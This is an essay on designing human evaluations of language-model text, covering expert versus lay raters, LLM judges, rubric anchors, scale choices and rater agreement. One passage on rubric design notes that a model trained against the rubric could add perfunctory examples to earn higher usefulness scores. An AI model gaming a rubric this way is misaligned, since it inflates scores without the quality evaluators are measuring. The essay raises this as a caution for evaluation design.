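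Physicians scored qualities such as accuracy and completeness, while lay people scored ease of understanding, trustworthiness and whether they could act on the advice. Because the two groups answered different questions, the results don't show that only experts could tell good systems from bad. The systems may have differed in accuracy but been equally readable, in which case both groups were right. Lay people tended to find ChatGPT's answers harder to understand when physicians considered them more accurate and complete, a trade-off that a study using only one of the groups would have missed.

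In *Limitations of the LLM-as-a-Judge Approach for Evaluating LLM Outputs*, Szymanski, Ziems and colleagues (2024) wrote 25 prompts about diet and 25 about mental health, and had two models answer each. They asked ten dietitians (for diet), ten clinical psychologists (for mental health), ten lay users in each field, and GPT-4 as an automated judge to pick the better answer overall.

| Share of matching choices | Diet | Mental health |
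|---|---|---|
| Experts with each other | 75% | 72% |
| Experts with GPT-4 | 64% | 60% |
| Lay users with GPT-4 | 80% | 80% |

Lay users agreed with GPT-4 in 80% of comparisons and dietitians in 64%, while guessing would produce about 50%. The researchers did not compare the two groups directly, but these rates imply that a lay user and a dietitian picked different answers in at least 16% of comparisons.

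The experts' written reasons suggest why. A dietitian rejected an answer for a misleading statement about carbohydrates. A psychologist objected to an answer that offered a probable diagnosis based on a couple of vague symptoms. The psychologist had seen this lead patients to arrive with a fixed and possibly mistaken view of themselves. GPT-4 often overlooked such problems. It also tended to rate more detailed answers as clearer, whereas the experts thought that too much detail could overwhelm a client. The experts therefore drew on knowledge of the readers as well as the facts.

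Experts can also share a preference when other people are divided. In *Exploring LLMs for Automated Generation and Adaptation of Questionnaires* (2025), 238 participants were fairly evenly divided between two versions of three survey questions, while most of the 13 experts favoured the same version of all three.

Szymanski and colleagues suggest that GPT-4 agreed more with lay users than with experts because developers had tuned it on lay people's preferences. In *LLMs instead of Human Judges?*, Bavaresco, Bernardi and colleagues (2024) found that all 11 models they tested also matched non-experts better than experts on graded ratings. However, the experts and non-experts had mostly rated different material, and the experts' material may have been harder.

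In the newer studies of emotional support, the models' ratings were closer to the experts' than to the lay raters'. The models had improved by then, and the researchers had also given them detailed rubrics. Kumar and colleagues had added examples scored by experts. GPT-4 had earlier received only a plain request for a preference. The finding that automated judges share lay tastes may therefore no longer hold for a current model with a good rubric. Technical errors remain a weak point for automated judges. *Reassessing High-Performing LLMs on Polish Medical Exams* (2026) reports a chance-corrected agreement of 0.649 between DeepSeek-V4-Pro and medical experts who marked the same exam answers. The experts concentrated on clinically relevant errors, while automated judges relied more on how closely an answer's wording matched the reference answer.

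### Authors as raters of text about their own papers

Chen and colleagues asked authors where the ideas in their own papers came from. In *Explaining Relationships Among Research Papers*, Li and Ouyang (2024) relied on similar inside knowledge to rate a model's writing. They had GPT-4 write eight versions of a paper's related-work section, which describes earlier research, giving the model different information for each. Each of 27 researchers had to choose a paper whose references they knew very well, either their own or one close to their own work, and scored all eight versions for it.

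The judges' criticism was unusually specific. One judge pointed out that a version misdescribed two of the cited works, including the source of one work's data. Others complained that the longest descriptions were of papers that were not central to the story.

Each paper had only one judge, so agreement cannot be calculated. Li and Ouyang attribute the wide variation in scores to personal taste in writing, but the papers also differed, so we cannot tell how much of the variation came from the judges.

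Authors may also favour accounts of their work that resemble their own. Versions that shared more wording with the published related-work section tended to receive higher overall scores (rank correlation of 0.59 across the eight versions' averages). The published sections may have been good models to follow, but some of the judges had written them, and a different account might have served other readers just as well. A judge's general fondness for their own paper is less of a problem here, because it would raise the scores of all eight versions alike.

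Goldberg, Stelmakh and colleagues (2023), in *Peer Reviews of Peer Reviews*, measured how authors' stake in the outcome affects their ratings. At NeurIPS 2022, a large machine-learning conference, they asked authors, reviewers and senior reviewers to score the quality of paper reviews on a seven-point scale. Authors scored reviews that recommended rejecting their papers 1.4 points lower than reviews that recommended accepting them. The analysis controlled for the reviews' length and for their quality as judged by people who had not written the paper. A study that asks authors to rate model-written reviews of their own papers could therefore favor the model that praises the papers most.

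An author's knowledge is still useful, and researchers can ask for it in a form that others can check. For example, an author can list the false statements in a summary and cite the passage in the paper that contradicts each one. Someone with no connection to the paper is a safer choice for scoring its significance or otherwise judging it.

### The effect of eligibility itself

The evidence suggests that untrained raters tend to score more generously than specialists and agree with each other less, and that they miss some faults specialists notice. The evidence for the first two differences comes mainly from studies of emotional support. Most of the studies also compared specialists with the general public, whereas an eligibility rule separates people who are much more alike, such as researchers with one published paper and those with two.

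The closest evidence comes from peer review. In *A Novice-Reviewer Experiment to Address Scarcity of Qualified Reviewers in Large Conferences*, Stelmakh, Shah and colleagues (2020) recruited junior researchers, most of whom would not have met the usual requirements for reviewing at ICML 2020. They had 134 write a trial review, chose the best 52, and offered them guidance during the conference. Senior reviewers gave the novices' reviews an average rating of 2.26 on a three-point scale, compared with 2.08 for the regular reviewers' reviews. The novices reported slightly less expertise than the regular reviewers but gave papers about the same average score (3.34 versus 3.25 on a six-point scale).

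The novice experiment shows that a trial task can find good reviewers whom a publication count would exclude, but it does not show that publication requirements are useless. The novices had passed a test that the regular reviewers had not taken, and they received extra reminders and advice. Most came from five leading American universities. Their reviews were also about two-thirds longer, which may have inflated their ratings. In a randomised experiment, Goldberg and colleagues padded ten reviews with repetition and filler, and the padded versions scored about half a point higher on the seven-point scale. Even the senior reviewers among the raters favoured them.

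Other conference data suggest the same. Goldberg and colleagues report that at NeurIPS 2020, senior reviewers rated the work of less experienced reviewers slightly higher than that of more experienced ones. Stelmakh and colleagues cite an analysis of NeurIPS 2016 that compared invited reviewers with reviewers recruited from among authors, many of them doctoral students. The groups did not differ significantly in scores or agreement, except that the recruited reviewers were slightly harsher about clarity. But all these reviewers judged papers by human authors.

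None of these studies isolates the effect of eligibility on ratings of model outputs. Doing so would require recruiting people from the same field who fall just above and just below a venue's threshold, and giving them the same items, rubric, training and pay. The university could run a small version by having researchers with one paper and researchers with two score the same sixty explanations. It should plant known errors in some of the explanations so that, if the two groups give different scores for correctness, it can tell which group was right.

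## Explaining a rubric with four categories and five levels

Two raters can give an explanation different scores because they judge it differently or because they read the scale differently. For correctness, one may use a 3 to mean "a few slips", while the other uses it to mean "I couldn't tell". The researchers have to write down what each score means, even for highly qualified raters, because experience publishing papers does not teach a rater what a 3 means in a particular study.

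The example rubric below is for the university's sixty explanations of research methods. It keeps correctness, completeness and clarity but replaces significance with usefulness, which reviewers are less likely to confuse with a conference criterion. Usefulness means how well an explanation prepares a new doctoral student to decide whether the method suits their data and to apply it.

### An illustrative rubric

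| Level | Correctness | Completeness | Clarity | Usefulness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | Contains no false statement about the method | Contains every listed step and precaution | A new student could follow every sentence on first reading | Covers when to use the method, when to avoid it, and an example with specific settings |
| 4 | Contains errors only in side details, such as a date, that would not affect a student's result | Contains every listed step but lacks a precaution | A student would have to reread one or two sentences | Covers two of these three |
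| 3 | Contains an error that would give a student a wrong result only in unusual cases | Lacks a listed step, but a student could infer it from the rest | A student would have to reread three or more sentences but would then understand them | Covers one of the three |
| 2 | A student who followed this would get a wrong result | Lacks one listed step that a student could not infer | A student could not understand one of the steps, even after rereading | Covers none of the three but describes the method specifically enough to try |
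| 1 | The central idea is wrong, so correcting single statements would not repair the text | Lacks two or more listed steps that a student could not infer | A student could not understand two or more of the steps | Covers none of the three and describes the method only in general terms |

The listed steps and precautions come from a specialist, who writes a list for each method before seeing the model's explanation of it.

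Raters also need rules for faults that could fall under more than one category. A wrong step lowers only the correctness score, and a missing step lowers only the completeness score. The clarity score depends on whether a student would understand the text, even if the text is wrong. Raters score usefulness as though someone had already corrected any errors.

Suppose one of the sixty items explains early stopping, which keeps a predictive model from training for so long that it memorises its examples. A researcher sets some data aside as a validation set, trains the model on the rest, and measures its error on the validation set after each pass through the training data. When that error has not fallen for several passes, the researcher stops training and keeps the version with the lowest validation error.

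The model's explanation is well written. It defines its terms, puts the steps in order, and includes an example in which a student stops after five passes without improvement. But its instruction to measure the error on the training set names the wrong dataset.

- Correctness: 2. Error on the training data usually keeps falling while the model memorises, so the student would train for too long and end up with the kind of model that early stopping exists to prevent. A rater might want to give a 4 because only one word is wrong, but the anchors concern the consequence of an error and not its length.
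- Completeness: 4. Every listed step is there, including the measurement, although it uses the wrong data. The explanation lacks one precaution, which is to keep a third dataset for the final test because the validation set has already influenced when training stopped.
- Clarity: 5. A student would know exactly what to do. That it is the wrong thing to do has already cost the explanation three levels of correctness.
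- Usefulness: 4. The explanation covers when to use early stopping and has an example with specific settings, but it never mentions when to avoid the method.

The text gets a 4 for usefulness, even though it would spoil a student's experiment, because the rule about corrected errors keeps one mistake from lowering two scores. Anyone who quotes the usefulness score should therefore quote the correctness score with it. If the university wants to know how useful the explanations are with their errors left in, it should ask that as a separate overall question and expect the answers to follow correctness closely.

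### Anchors that describe something a rater can point to

If levels are labelled only with words such as "good", each rater has to decide what the words mean. In *Statistical Multicriteria Evaluation of LLM-Generated Text* (2025), two people rated 300 machine-written continuations of articles on a five-level scale of Excellent, Very Good, Good, Fair and Very Poor. Each level had a description, but the descriptions mixed several qualities. Level 2, for example, covered significant problems with clarity, organisation or accuracy, so a clear text full of errors had no obvious place. The two raters were within one level of each other 82.7% of the time. This is a lenient test, because a rater who always answered 3 would be within one level of every 2, 3 and 4. Weighted kappa was only 0.324. The wording may not be the cause, since people also disagree about open-ended prose when the levels are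 better described.

*ProReviewer* (Fang, Feng and Gurevych, 2026) used more concrete anchors to evaluate a system that writes reviews of scientific papers. Its rubric has four categories, each with five levels: actionability (whether authors can tell what to change), grounding (whether a criticism identifies the part of the paper it concerns), technical depth, and verifiability (whether the reviewer supports the claim). For actionability, a comment scores 5 if it gives an "Explicit action with concrete implementation details". It scores 4 if authors must infer the action but the guidance is concrete, 3 if the action is explicit but the guidance is vague, and 2 if the action is implicit and the guidance is vague. A comment with no meaningful guidance scores 1. A rater can place almost any comment by asking whether it states an action and whether it explains how to carry it out.

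The order of the middle levels is still a value judgement. For grounding, a criticism that names the section but not the problem gets a 4, while one that makes the problem clear but not its location gets a 3. Many authors would rather know what is wrong than where it is. Raters who share that preference may want to swap the two levels, and anyone who averages the scores accepts the published order. Researchers who are unsure of the order can ask raters separately whether the criticism identifies the location and whether it makes the problem clear, then decide later how to weigh the two yes-or-no answers.

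Even concrete anchors leave borderline cases. *Reward Modeling for Scientific Writing Evaluation* (2026), which uses nearly the same levels for actionability, settles one of them by counting a clarification question as an explicit action if it gives authors something direct to do. Without this rule, raters could reasonably disagree about a comment such as "Did you give the baseline the same amount of training?" Researchers seldom foresee all such cases, so they usually develop these rules from a pilot round.

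A text can also have the observable features a rubric rewards without having the quality they are meant to indicate. In the illustrative rubric, an explanation gains a level of usefulness by containing an example, even a perfunctory one, so a model trained against the rubric would soon add an example to everything. The correctness anchors are harder to apply, because a rater has to work out what would happen to a student who followed the text, but they are closer to what the university cares about, and a model cannot satisfy them by adding a paragraph.

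The completeness anchors depend on the quality of the specialist's lists. *OpenScholar* (2024), which tested a system that answers questions from the scientific literature, included such lists for 100 computer-science questions. Annotators searched the web and recorded the key ingredients of a correct answer, an average of 4.4 per question, marking each as a "must-have" or "nice-to-have". For ten questions, two annotators wrote separate lists, and the researchers scored four systems' answers against each list. The two sets of scores had an average correlation of about 0.6, excluding general criteria such as length and citations. That figure is rough because each question had only four answers, but it suggests that who writes the list affects which answers look complete.

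The lists also tended to include background that a question did not strictly require, and language models are good at supplying such background. Seeing the four systems' answers before finalising the lists may have encouraged the annotators to include it. A specialist who writes the list for early stopping without seeing the model's explanation is less likely to treat whatever the model included as essential.

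### What raters need to know before they score

Raters need to know which unit of text they are scoring. Fang and colleagues' anchors fit a single comment best, but a review may contain one precise suggestion and five vague ones. *PRISM* (2026) uses a language model to split each review into its smallest separate comments and score each comment from 0 to 2 on five qualities. A comment's score is its total divided by ten, and the review's score is the average over its comments. This simplifies each judgement but leaves the formula to account for mixed quality. A review with one perfect comment scores 1.0, and adding a helpful comment that earns six points out of ten lowers the score to 0.8, although the authors now have more to work with. The university's raters score each explanation as a whole, and when its quality is mixed, the correctness anchors base the score on the most harmful error.

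Raters also need to know what to read for each score, and in what order. Song, Song and colleagues (2026), in *PaperOrchestra*, asked 11 AI researchers to compare research papers, including some written by their automated system. They told the raters to judge the literature review from the introduction and related-work section alone, to judge overall quality from a full reading, and to ignore conference templates, watermarks and author names. A rater who has just read the original paper on a method can fill gaps in the explanation without noticing, so the university should have raters score clarity before they open the paper, and require them to open it before they score correctness.

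*SurveyReview* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) collected 1,630 peer-review reports on 675 survey papers, which summarise the research on a topic. Raters read each report and scored how favourably the reviewer had judged the survey's readability, structure, comprehensiveness and criticalness (depth of analysis and original insight). If a reviewer praised the structure of a badly organised survey, the correct structure score was high. Chance-corrected agreement on a sample of 280 scores was 0.74. This shows that people can interpret reviews in much the same way, but it is little evidence of whether they would agree on the surveys themselves.

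Some items will not fit a category, and raters will be unable to judge others. Zhang and colleagues coded these cases separately, with 0 for a quality that the reviewer did not mention and −3 for one that the rater could not determine, and left both out of the final data. Fang and colleagues recorded an X for verifiability when a comment made no claim but then converted the X to 0, so a comment with nothing to verify counted as a bad one. The university should offer "does not apply" and "cannot judge" as separate answers, ask for a brief reason, and keep both out of the averages. Without these options, a rater who cannot judge an item will often give it a 3. Words are safer than numeric codes here because a −3 left in a spreadsheet by mistake looks like a very low score.

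Published rubrics give a 3 quite different meanings. *OpenScholar* treats a 3 for usefulness as neutral. *ActReview* (2026), in its guide for automated judges of review comments, labels a 3 "Adequate" and uses it for a comment that is partly actionable but lacks important detail. *Statistical Multicriteria Evaluation of LLM-Generated Text* labels it "Good". Raters may also assume a fourth meaning, "about average for this batch". This is the most damaging one for a study that follows a model over time, because raters who grade each batch against its own average will give a much-improved model the same scores as its predecessor. The university's instructions should therefore explain that a 3 means only what its anchor describes, and that nobody should give a 3 if none of the sixty explanations fits that description.

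### How many levels, and which ones to describe

A scale with an even number of levels has no midpoint, so raters must choose a side. Zhang and colleagues used four levels: −2 (strongly negative), −1 (mildly negative), +1 (mildly positive) and +2 (strongly positive). This suits their task because a reviewer's remark about structure is usually a complaint or a compliment, but a reviewer who thought the structure acceptable has to be scored as negative or positive, or coded "cannot determine". About 66% of the scores were −1 and 25% were +1, so raters made little use of the ends of the scale. In practice, the four levels came close to a choice between negative and positive.

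The missing midpoint also affects how much each error counts. Zhang and colleagues compared automated scores with human ones by squaring the difference. The distance from −2 to −1 is one, but the distance from −1 to +1 is two, so mistaking a mild complaint for mild praise adds four times as much squared error as mistaking a strong complaint for a mild one. That penalty may be sensible, but it comes from the numbering of the levels and should be chosen deliberately. Disagreements between human raters are hard to interpret for the same reason. Of 70 disagreements in the sample, 48 were one level apart and 22 were two levels apart. Zhang and colleagues call most of them local, but they do not report how many crossed from negative to positive.

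A midpoint is worth keeping when it describes a distinct level of quality. In the illustrative rubric, a 3 for correctness means an error that matters only in unusual cases. With four levels, raters would have to call that error either harmless or harmful. If the midpoint could only be described as "neither good nor bad", the university would lose little by dropping it.

The case for scales with very many levels is weaker. Few people can explain the difference between a 71 and a 74. *Grading Scale Impact on LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) compared three scales, among them 0–5 and 0–100, and found that people and language models agreed most closely on 0–5. The result doesn't settle the choice between four levels and five, since a 0–5 scale has six.

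Researchers can save effort by describing only the ends of a scale. *SciRAG* (2025), which evaluates another system for answering questions from the literature, took its four categories from *OpenScholar* and scored them from 1 to 5, but described only levels 1 and 5. For coverage, an answer that scores 1 misses most of the key areas, and one that scores 5 gives a thorough overview with diverse papers and viewpoints. Raters can learn such a rubric quickly, but most answers fall between the two descriptions, so each rater has to decide alone what separates a 2 from a 3.

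A rubric that describes all five levels in four categories needs twenty anchors, which raters must read, remember and look up. The anchors also show raters and readers that the steps between levels are uneven. On correctness, the difference between a 5 and a 4 is a wrong date, while the difference between a 3 and a 2 is a spoiled experiment. Averaging the scores still treats these steps as equal, as it would with any five-level scale.

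Researchers can also reduce the number of levels after collecting the ratings. In *CQA-EVAL*, Bologna, Pan and colleagues (2025) hired six physicians to evaluate answers to patients' medical questions. The physicians rated statements such as "the answer aligns with current medical knowledge" on five levels: disagree, partially disagree, neutral, partially agree and agree. Before calculating inter-annotator agreement, Bologna and colleagues merged "partially agree" with "agree" and "partially disagree" with "disagree", leaving three levels. They explain that the finer distinctions added variability without adding value. This is plausible when "partially agree" has no anchor, since one physician may choose it for an answer with a small error and another out of caution.

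Merging works best when the levels being combined share a practical meaning. In the illustrative rubric, a text rated 1 or 2 for correctness would mislead a student and a text rated 4 or 5 would not, so three merged levels would still be enough to answer the university's main question. However, a merged scale cannot separate a 4 from a 5, which may be the only difference between two strong models. Researchers should choose the merged levels before seeing the ratings, so that they cannot try several versions and report the one with the highest agreement. If they already know that they will use only three levels, they should give raters a three-level scale with an anchor for each level.

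### Scores or comparisons

Fang and colleagues defined five levels for each category, but only automated judges used them to give scores. The five human raters, who had experience reviewing for AI conferences, compared two anonymous reviews of the same paper and chose the better one, or a tie, in each category. They had the level descriptions, so they shared an understanding of terms like "more actionable" without having to decide between a 3 and a 4.

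Comparisons need more planning as the number of systems grows. Five systems make ten pairs. Fang and colleagues had raters judge five of the ten for each paper and rotated the pairs so that the full set of papers covered all ten. When they later added two more systems, raters had to compare the new systems with ProReviewer in another round. The estimates for those two systems are roughly half as precise as the others. With a rating scale, raters could have scored the new systems without comparing them with others, provided that they still applied the scale as before.

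A comparison also doesn't measure whether the better text is good. Raters preferred ProReviewer's reviews to those of every other system on three of the four categories. But in a separate test on papers containing a deliberately inserted logical error, its reviews mentioned the error in only 27% of cases, which was still the highest rate of any system tested.

A text's score can also depend on what raters see beside it. In *OpenScholar*, experts saw a model's answer beside one written by a person, scored both from 1 to 5, and then chose which they preferred. The human answers came from the same 108 questions each time, but their published scores for coverage averaged about 4.3 beside answers from GPT-4o, which had no access to a search tool, and about 3.5 beside answers from the strongest version of OpenScholar. Different experts may have rated the different pairings, which could explain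 part of the gap. But a human answer probably seems less complete next to one that is more than twice as long. Researchers who want scores that don't depend on a comparison should show raters one text at a time.

Whether the university should use scores or comparisons depends on what it plans to do with the results. If it wants to publish only the explanations that average 4 or more, it needs scores. If it wants to know which of two models to license, asking raters to compare the models' explanations of the same method is simpler and less affected by how strict each rater is.

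### When one judgement affects another

The halo effect can make a fluent text seem correct, but it can also make an incorrect text seem unclear. For example, a rater who finds the wrong dataset in the explanation of early stopping may mark it down for clarity out of irritation. Fang and colleagues told their raters to judge each category independently and to ignore length, and Song and colleagues gave a similar warning about length. Such instructions are easy to give, but people are poor at setting aside an impression they have already formed.

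Changing the task is a stronger remedy. Song and colleagues had raters answer 12 specific questions about each pair of papers before giving an overall verdict, so the verdict could not influence the answers. The questions may have influenced the verdict, however, by drawing attention to qualities that raters would otherwise have ignored. The university could ask raters to score all sixty explanations for clarity and then, on another day, for correctness. Raters would have to read everything twice, but would be less likely to remember their impressions from the first reading.

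Instructions cannot separate categories that overlap by definition. In *Uncertainty-Aware Generation and Decision-Making Under Ambiguity* (2026), the criteria for rating computer-generated reviews include actionability, groundedness, verifiability and helpfulness. The criteria define a helpful review as one that is actionable, grounded in a specific part of the paper and supported by justification or evidence. A review that scores well on the first three must therefore score well on helpfulness, so a high correlation between helpfulness and the other scores would not show that raters had confirmed anything. *ActReview* includes an overall score for usefulness to authors, but under its guide this score is not simply the average of the others, so a fatal flaw can outweigh several strengths.

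Another way to keep categories apart is to ask a question only if the text has passed an earlier one. In *CoCoReviewBench* (2026), an automated judge first decides whether a review comment makes a claim. If it doesn't, the judge skips actionability and verifiability and records an X for both. The university could similarly have raters first check whether an explanation describes the method named in its title. If it doesn't, they would give it a 1 for correctness and skip completeness and usefulness, which saves time and avoids meaningless scores.

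The answer to the opening question then determines how many scores a rater gives. If rater A decides that an explanation describes the wrong method and rater B decides that it describes the right method badly, A gives two scores and B gives four. The item drops out of any comparison of their completeness scores, although it is one of the items on which they disagree most, so agreement on completeness will look better than it should. Researchers who use such a question should report agreement on the question itself and have an additional rater settle the disputed items.

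### Whole texts or single sentences

Bologna and colleagues tested whether expert ratings are more reliable when experts rate single sentences instead of whole answers. They took 100 real patient questions and collected three answers to each, one from physicians and one each from two older models, GPT-4 and Llama 3.1. Three physicians rated every answer for correctness, relevance to the question and communication of risks. They rated some answers as a whole and others one highlighted sentence at a time, with up to six sentences chosen at random from each answer.

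| Chance-corrected agreement | Whole answer | Single sentences |
|---|---|---|
| Correctness | 0.74 | 0.88 to 0.90 |
| Relevance | 0.71 | 0.29 to 0.32 |
| Communication of risks | 0.24 | 0.27 to 0.43 |

The ranges reflect two ways of summarising the sentence ratings. Rating by sentence raised agreement on correctness, probably because a physician can check a single claim against medical knowledge, but sharply lowered agreement on relevance. A sentence about how ringworm spreads may be relevant or a digression depending on the rest of the answer, and one physician complained that the highlighted sentences were tricky for this reason. Agreement about risks was low in both designs. A rater has to think of a missing warning to notice its absence, and splitting the answer into sentences doesn't help with that.

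Another, less flattering reason for the high agreement figures for correctness is that physicians judged nearly every sentence correct. The coefficient that Bologna and colleagues used bases chance agreement only on the number of levels, so it rises when most ratings fall on the same level.

The ranking of the answers also differed between the two designs. When raters judged whole answers, the physicians' answers averaged 0.78 for correctness on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.92 and 0.93 for the models. When raters judged individual sentences, the physicians' answers averaged 0.99, ahead of GPT-4 at 0.98 and Llama at 0.93. Bologna and colleagues suspect that the physicians' answers, which were the shortest, had seemed less correct because they were less elaborate. If so, length and style spilled over into the correctness ratings. But some of the lower score for whole answers may have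 been deserved, because an answer can mislead by leaving something out even if each of its sentences is true, and rating by sentence would hide that.

Rating six sentences from an answer took about 460 seconds, compared with 239 for rating the whole answer. Bologna and colleagues found that rating three sentences was nearly as informative as rating six, with a rank correlation above 0.8 between the two sets of ratings, and took about as long as rating the whole answer. They recommend rating three sentences in studies with little money.

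Checking only a random sample of sentences would be a poor choice for the university. Suppose the explanation of early stopping has eight sentences, and one names the wrong dataset. Raters who checked three sentences at random would miss that one five times in eight. Sampling can work for estimating a model's average accuracy over hundreds of answers, but it is unsafe for deciding whether to give a single explanation to students. The university's raters should check every sentence for correctness, set the correctness level by the most harmful error, and score completeness, clarity and usefulness on the explanation as a whole.

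## Training raters and keeping their ratings independent

The university now has a rubric, but its three raters will still interpret it differently where the wording is incomplete. Training makes their interpretations more alike. However, too much discussion can teach raters to predict each other's scores, which makes their agreement poor evidence about the text. Researchers therefore train raters as a group but collect the final scores from each rater separately.

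### From the rubric to the final scores

Once raters have discussed an explanation during training, their scores for it are no longer independent, so it can't be used in the evaluation. The university should therefore have the model write about forty extra explanations for training, on methods drawn from the same papers, and not show raters the original sixty until training is over.

The researchers score a few of the extra explanations in advance, with a reason for each score, to use as worked examples. In *Is Peer Review Really in Decline?*, Kuznetsov, Nayak and colleagues (2026) had raters judge the quality of conference reviews. To illustrate the levels of substantiveness, meaning how many sides of a paper a review discusses, they cut a single review down in stages. The full review is a 5. At level 3, complaints that took several sentences have shrunk to one sentence each, and at level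 1 the only criticism left is "Evaluation has to be improved." A rater can compare neighbouring versions and see what lowered the score. However, the versions get shorter as they get worse, so a rater might conclude that long reviews deserve high scores. The university can prevent this in its correctness examples by replacing a correct sentence with a wrong one of similar length.

Next, in a pilot, each rater scores perhaps ten of the extra explanations alone, and then the raters meet to compare scores. Suppose one explanation covers how to standardise a variable. The prose correctly describes subtracting the mean and dividing by the standard deviation, but the formula underneath divides by the variance. For correctness, rater A gives a 2, rater B a 5 and rater C a 4. At the meeting, B admits skipping the formula, an ordinary slip that the researchers can address by reminding raters to read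 formulas. A and C both saw the error but disagree about whether the correct prose makes up for it, and the rubric doesn't cover this. The researchers add a rule that an error counts in full even if the text is right elsewhere, because a student can't know which version to trust. Under this rule, the item gets a 2.

The revised rubric then needs to be tested on explanations that nobody has discussed, since raters remember what they decided about the pilot items. In *Common Law Annotations*, Lee, DeLucia and colleagues (2023) had pairs of researchers rate 50 chatbot replies, discuss their differences, and rate the same replies again in a new order until they agreed well. When the pairs moved on to 50 new replies, their agreement fell, although they needed less discussion to restore it. Lee and colleagues also estimated that a kappa calculated from 50 items is uncertain by about ±0.1. The university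 has only about twenty-five extra explanations left, so its estimate would be even less certain. The researchers could use it to find a category that the raters don't understand, but not to distinguish an agreement of 0.6 from one of 0.7. If agreement on a category is low, the raters discuss it, the researchers revise the rubric again, and the next test uses new items.

The raters score the sixty explanations alone and don't discuss any of them until every score is in. If the explanations come from two models, the researchers remove the models' names, because a rater who expects one model to be better may forgive its mistakes. Each rater also gets the explanations in a different random order, because raters tire and their standards drift, and a shared order would put the same explanations last for everyone.

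Schmidt, Crisostomi and colleagues (2026) took similar precautions in a study of search systems reported in *Rubric-Calibrated Preferences*. Raters judged how well documents from two systems' top-five lists answered a query. They saw the documents as a single shuffled set and did not know which system had chosen which document, so they could not favour either system.

### An improvement measured on the training items

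Kuznetsov and colleagues wanted human ratings to check an automated measure of review quality. They first tried another team's guideline, which has 12 categories plus an overall score. On 30 reviews, they report an average Krippendorff's alpha (a chance-corrected coefficient for any number of raters) of 0.18 across the 12 categories. They then wrote a new guideline with six categories and report an average of 0.55 for three of them. The new guideline may not explain the whole increase, because other things changed too.

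The agreement score of 0.55 comes from the same 30 reviews that the team used to refine the new guideline. Two raters drafted it, scored those reviews, discussed the ambiguities and revised the wording. A third rater received training, practised on three reviews, and then scored the 30. Both guidelines were tested on the same reviews, so neither had easier material. But two of the three raters had already discussed the difficult cases and settled disputes about them, which partly explains their agreement.

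The third rater's agreement with the two drafters would be more informative than the combined figure, because it comes closer to a fresh test. The team had another 70 reviews, but only one person rated each of them, so agreement can't be measured there. Having a second person rate 30 of them would have been enough to provide the missing check.

The raters were also more familiar with the new guideline, since two of them had written it and the third had been trained to use it. They used the earlier guideline as outsiders, and Kuznetsov and colleagues suggest that it may need task-specific training to work.

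The categories changed as well.

| Category in the new guideline | Alpha, earlier guideline | Alpha, new guideline | Weighted agreement, new guideline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Substantiveness | – | 0.615 | – |
| Actionability | 0.248 | 0.531 | – |
| Grounding | – | 0.493 | – |
| Stance | – | – | 0.953 |
| Objectivity | 0.075 | – | 0.988 |
| Readability | −0.187 (as "clarity and readability") | – | 0.982 |

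The average alpha of 0.55 covers three categories, half of those in the new guideline, while the earlier guideline's average covers all of its categories. The earlier average was pulled down by low values for objectivity and readability, whose counterparts are excluded from the 0.55. More than 90% of the new ratings in these categories fell on one level, and such skew can make alpha misleading. Kuznetsov and colleagues therefore switched to a weighted agreement figure for them, which is reasonable but means the two averages are not directly comparable. The closest to a like-for-like comparison here is actionability, the only one of the three categories that appears by name in the earlier guideline, and its alpha roughly doubled.

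The instructions may have contributed to the skew. Raters were supposed to give a low objectivity score only to obviously one-sided reviews, so most reviews would get the same score.

The 0.18 is also too high, because the 12 values in the paper's table average 0.00. They average 0.18 only if one drops the minus signs from six of them. A negative alpha means that raters agreed less than chance would predict, so dropping the signs makes agreement under the earlier guideline look better than it was. The new guideline is probably a real improvement, since it defines its levels concretely and agreement on actionability rose so much. But new raters would probably not reach 0.55 on new reviews.

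### Tests alongside credentials

A test can show more directly than a publication record whether someone can apply a particular rubric, and researchers can give one even to people who already have credentials. In *Eye of Judgement*, Martynov, Mordasheva and colleagues (2025) selected, trained and examined domain experts to form the panels that built POLLUX, a benchmark of text generation in Russian. A test can also replace a credential, as the trial review did for the junior researchers Stelmakh and colleagues recruited.

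In *A Needle in a Haystack*, Zhang, Mille and colleagues (2023) tested 200 crowd workers to find people who could evaluate summaries. They gave each worker three documents with summaries and asked six yes-or-no questions about each summary, such as whether all its information came from the document. Sixty-two workers failed a simple check that they were reading the instructions. Only 26 passed the test, which allowed at most one answer that differed from the researchers' own. Those 26 could then rate 40 summaries in a longer task, which 12 finished. The search cost $514, or about $43 for each of those 12 workers.

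Eight of the 12 then completed a new task, comparing the information in pairs of summaries. Their alpha was 0.534, compared with 0.080 for workers who had not taken the test. On a sample of 50 questions, their scores had a correlation of 0.03 with experts' scores, with a confidence interval from −0.61 to 0.65. The interval is so wide that the selected workers may have matched the experts well or not at all. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that their procedure does not guarantee correct ratings.

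A test of this kind selects people who agree with its answer key, so they will tend to agree with each other. This does little harm if the key is provably right. For example, the university could give candidates six explanations, plant a known error in three of them, and admit those who find the errors without reporting false ones. There is no provably right key for usefulness, so the university shouldn't fail a specialist for having an unusual view of which points matter most. A test can still check whether a candidate noticed that an explanation lacks an example, since the rubric asks for one.

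### Agreement that researchers produce themselves

Letting raters talk while they are still rating is the easiest way to raise agreement, but researchers can't tell from matching scores whether one rater gave in to another. Researchers can still benefit from discussion if they save each rater's original scores before the discussion, calculate agreement from those, and store any revised scores separately. They can also measure agreement against people who took no part in it, as Baig and colleagues did.

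Rules for borderline cases can also raise agreement without improving the scores. The title of Lee and colleagues' paper refers to common law, in which courts follow earlier decisions. Raters who settle borderline cases one by one set precedents in a similar way, and two groups can set different ones.

To test this, Lee and colleagues formed six pairs from among themselves. Using the same short definitions, every pair scored replies on five levels for appropriateness, information content and humanlikeness (whether a person could have written the reply). The two pairs that repeatedly discussed and re-rated the same replies reached the target, an average weighted kappa of 0.7, but the four pairs that received new replies in every round never did. Lee and colleagues think repetition helped the raters learn the rules, but the successful pairs may also have remembered individual replies.

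The pairs' rules for information content had little in common. One pair scored how specific a reply was, while another considered its length and whether it was factually correct. Two pairs gave a relevant reply at least a 3 even if it contained nothing new, and two others gave such a reply a low score. On humanlikeness, a reply that only repeated the other speaker's words could score high under some pairs' rules and low under others'. So agreement was higher within pairs than between them. The difference was smaller for appropriateness, because every pair had independently chosen to ask whether the reply made sense in context.

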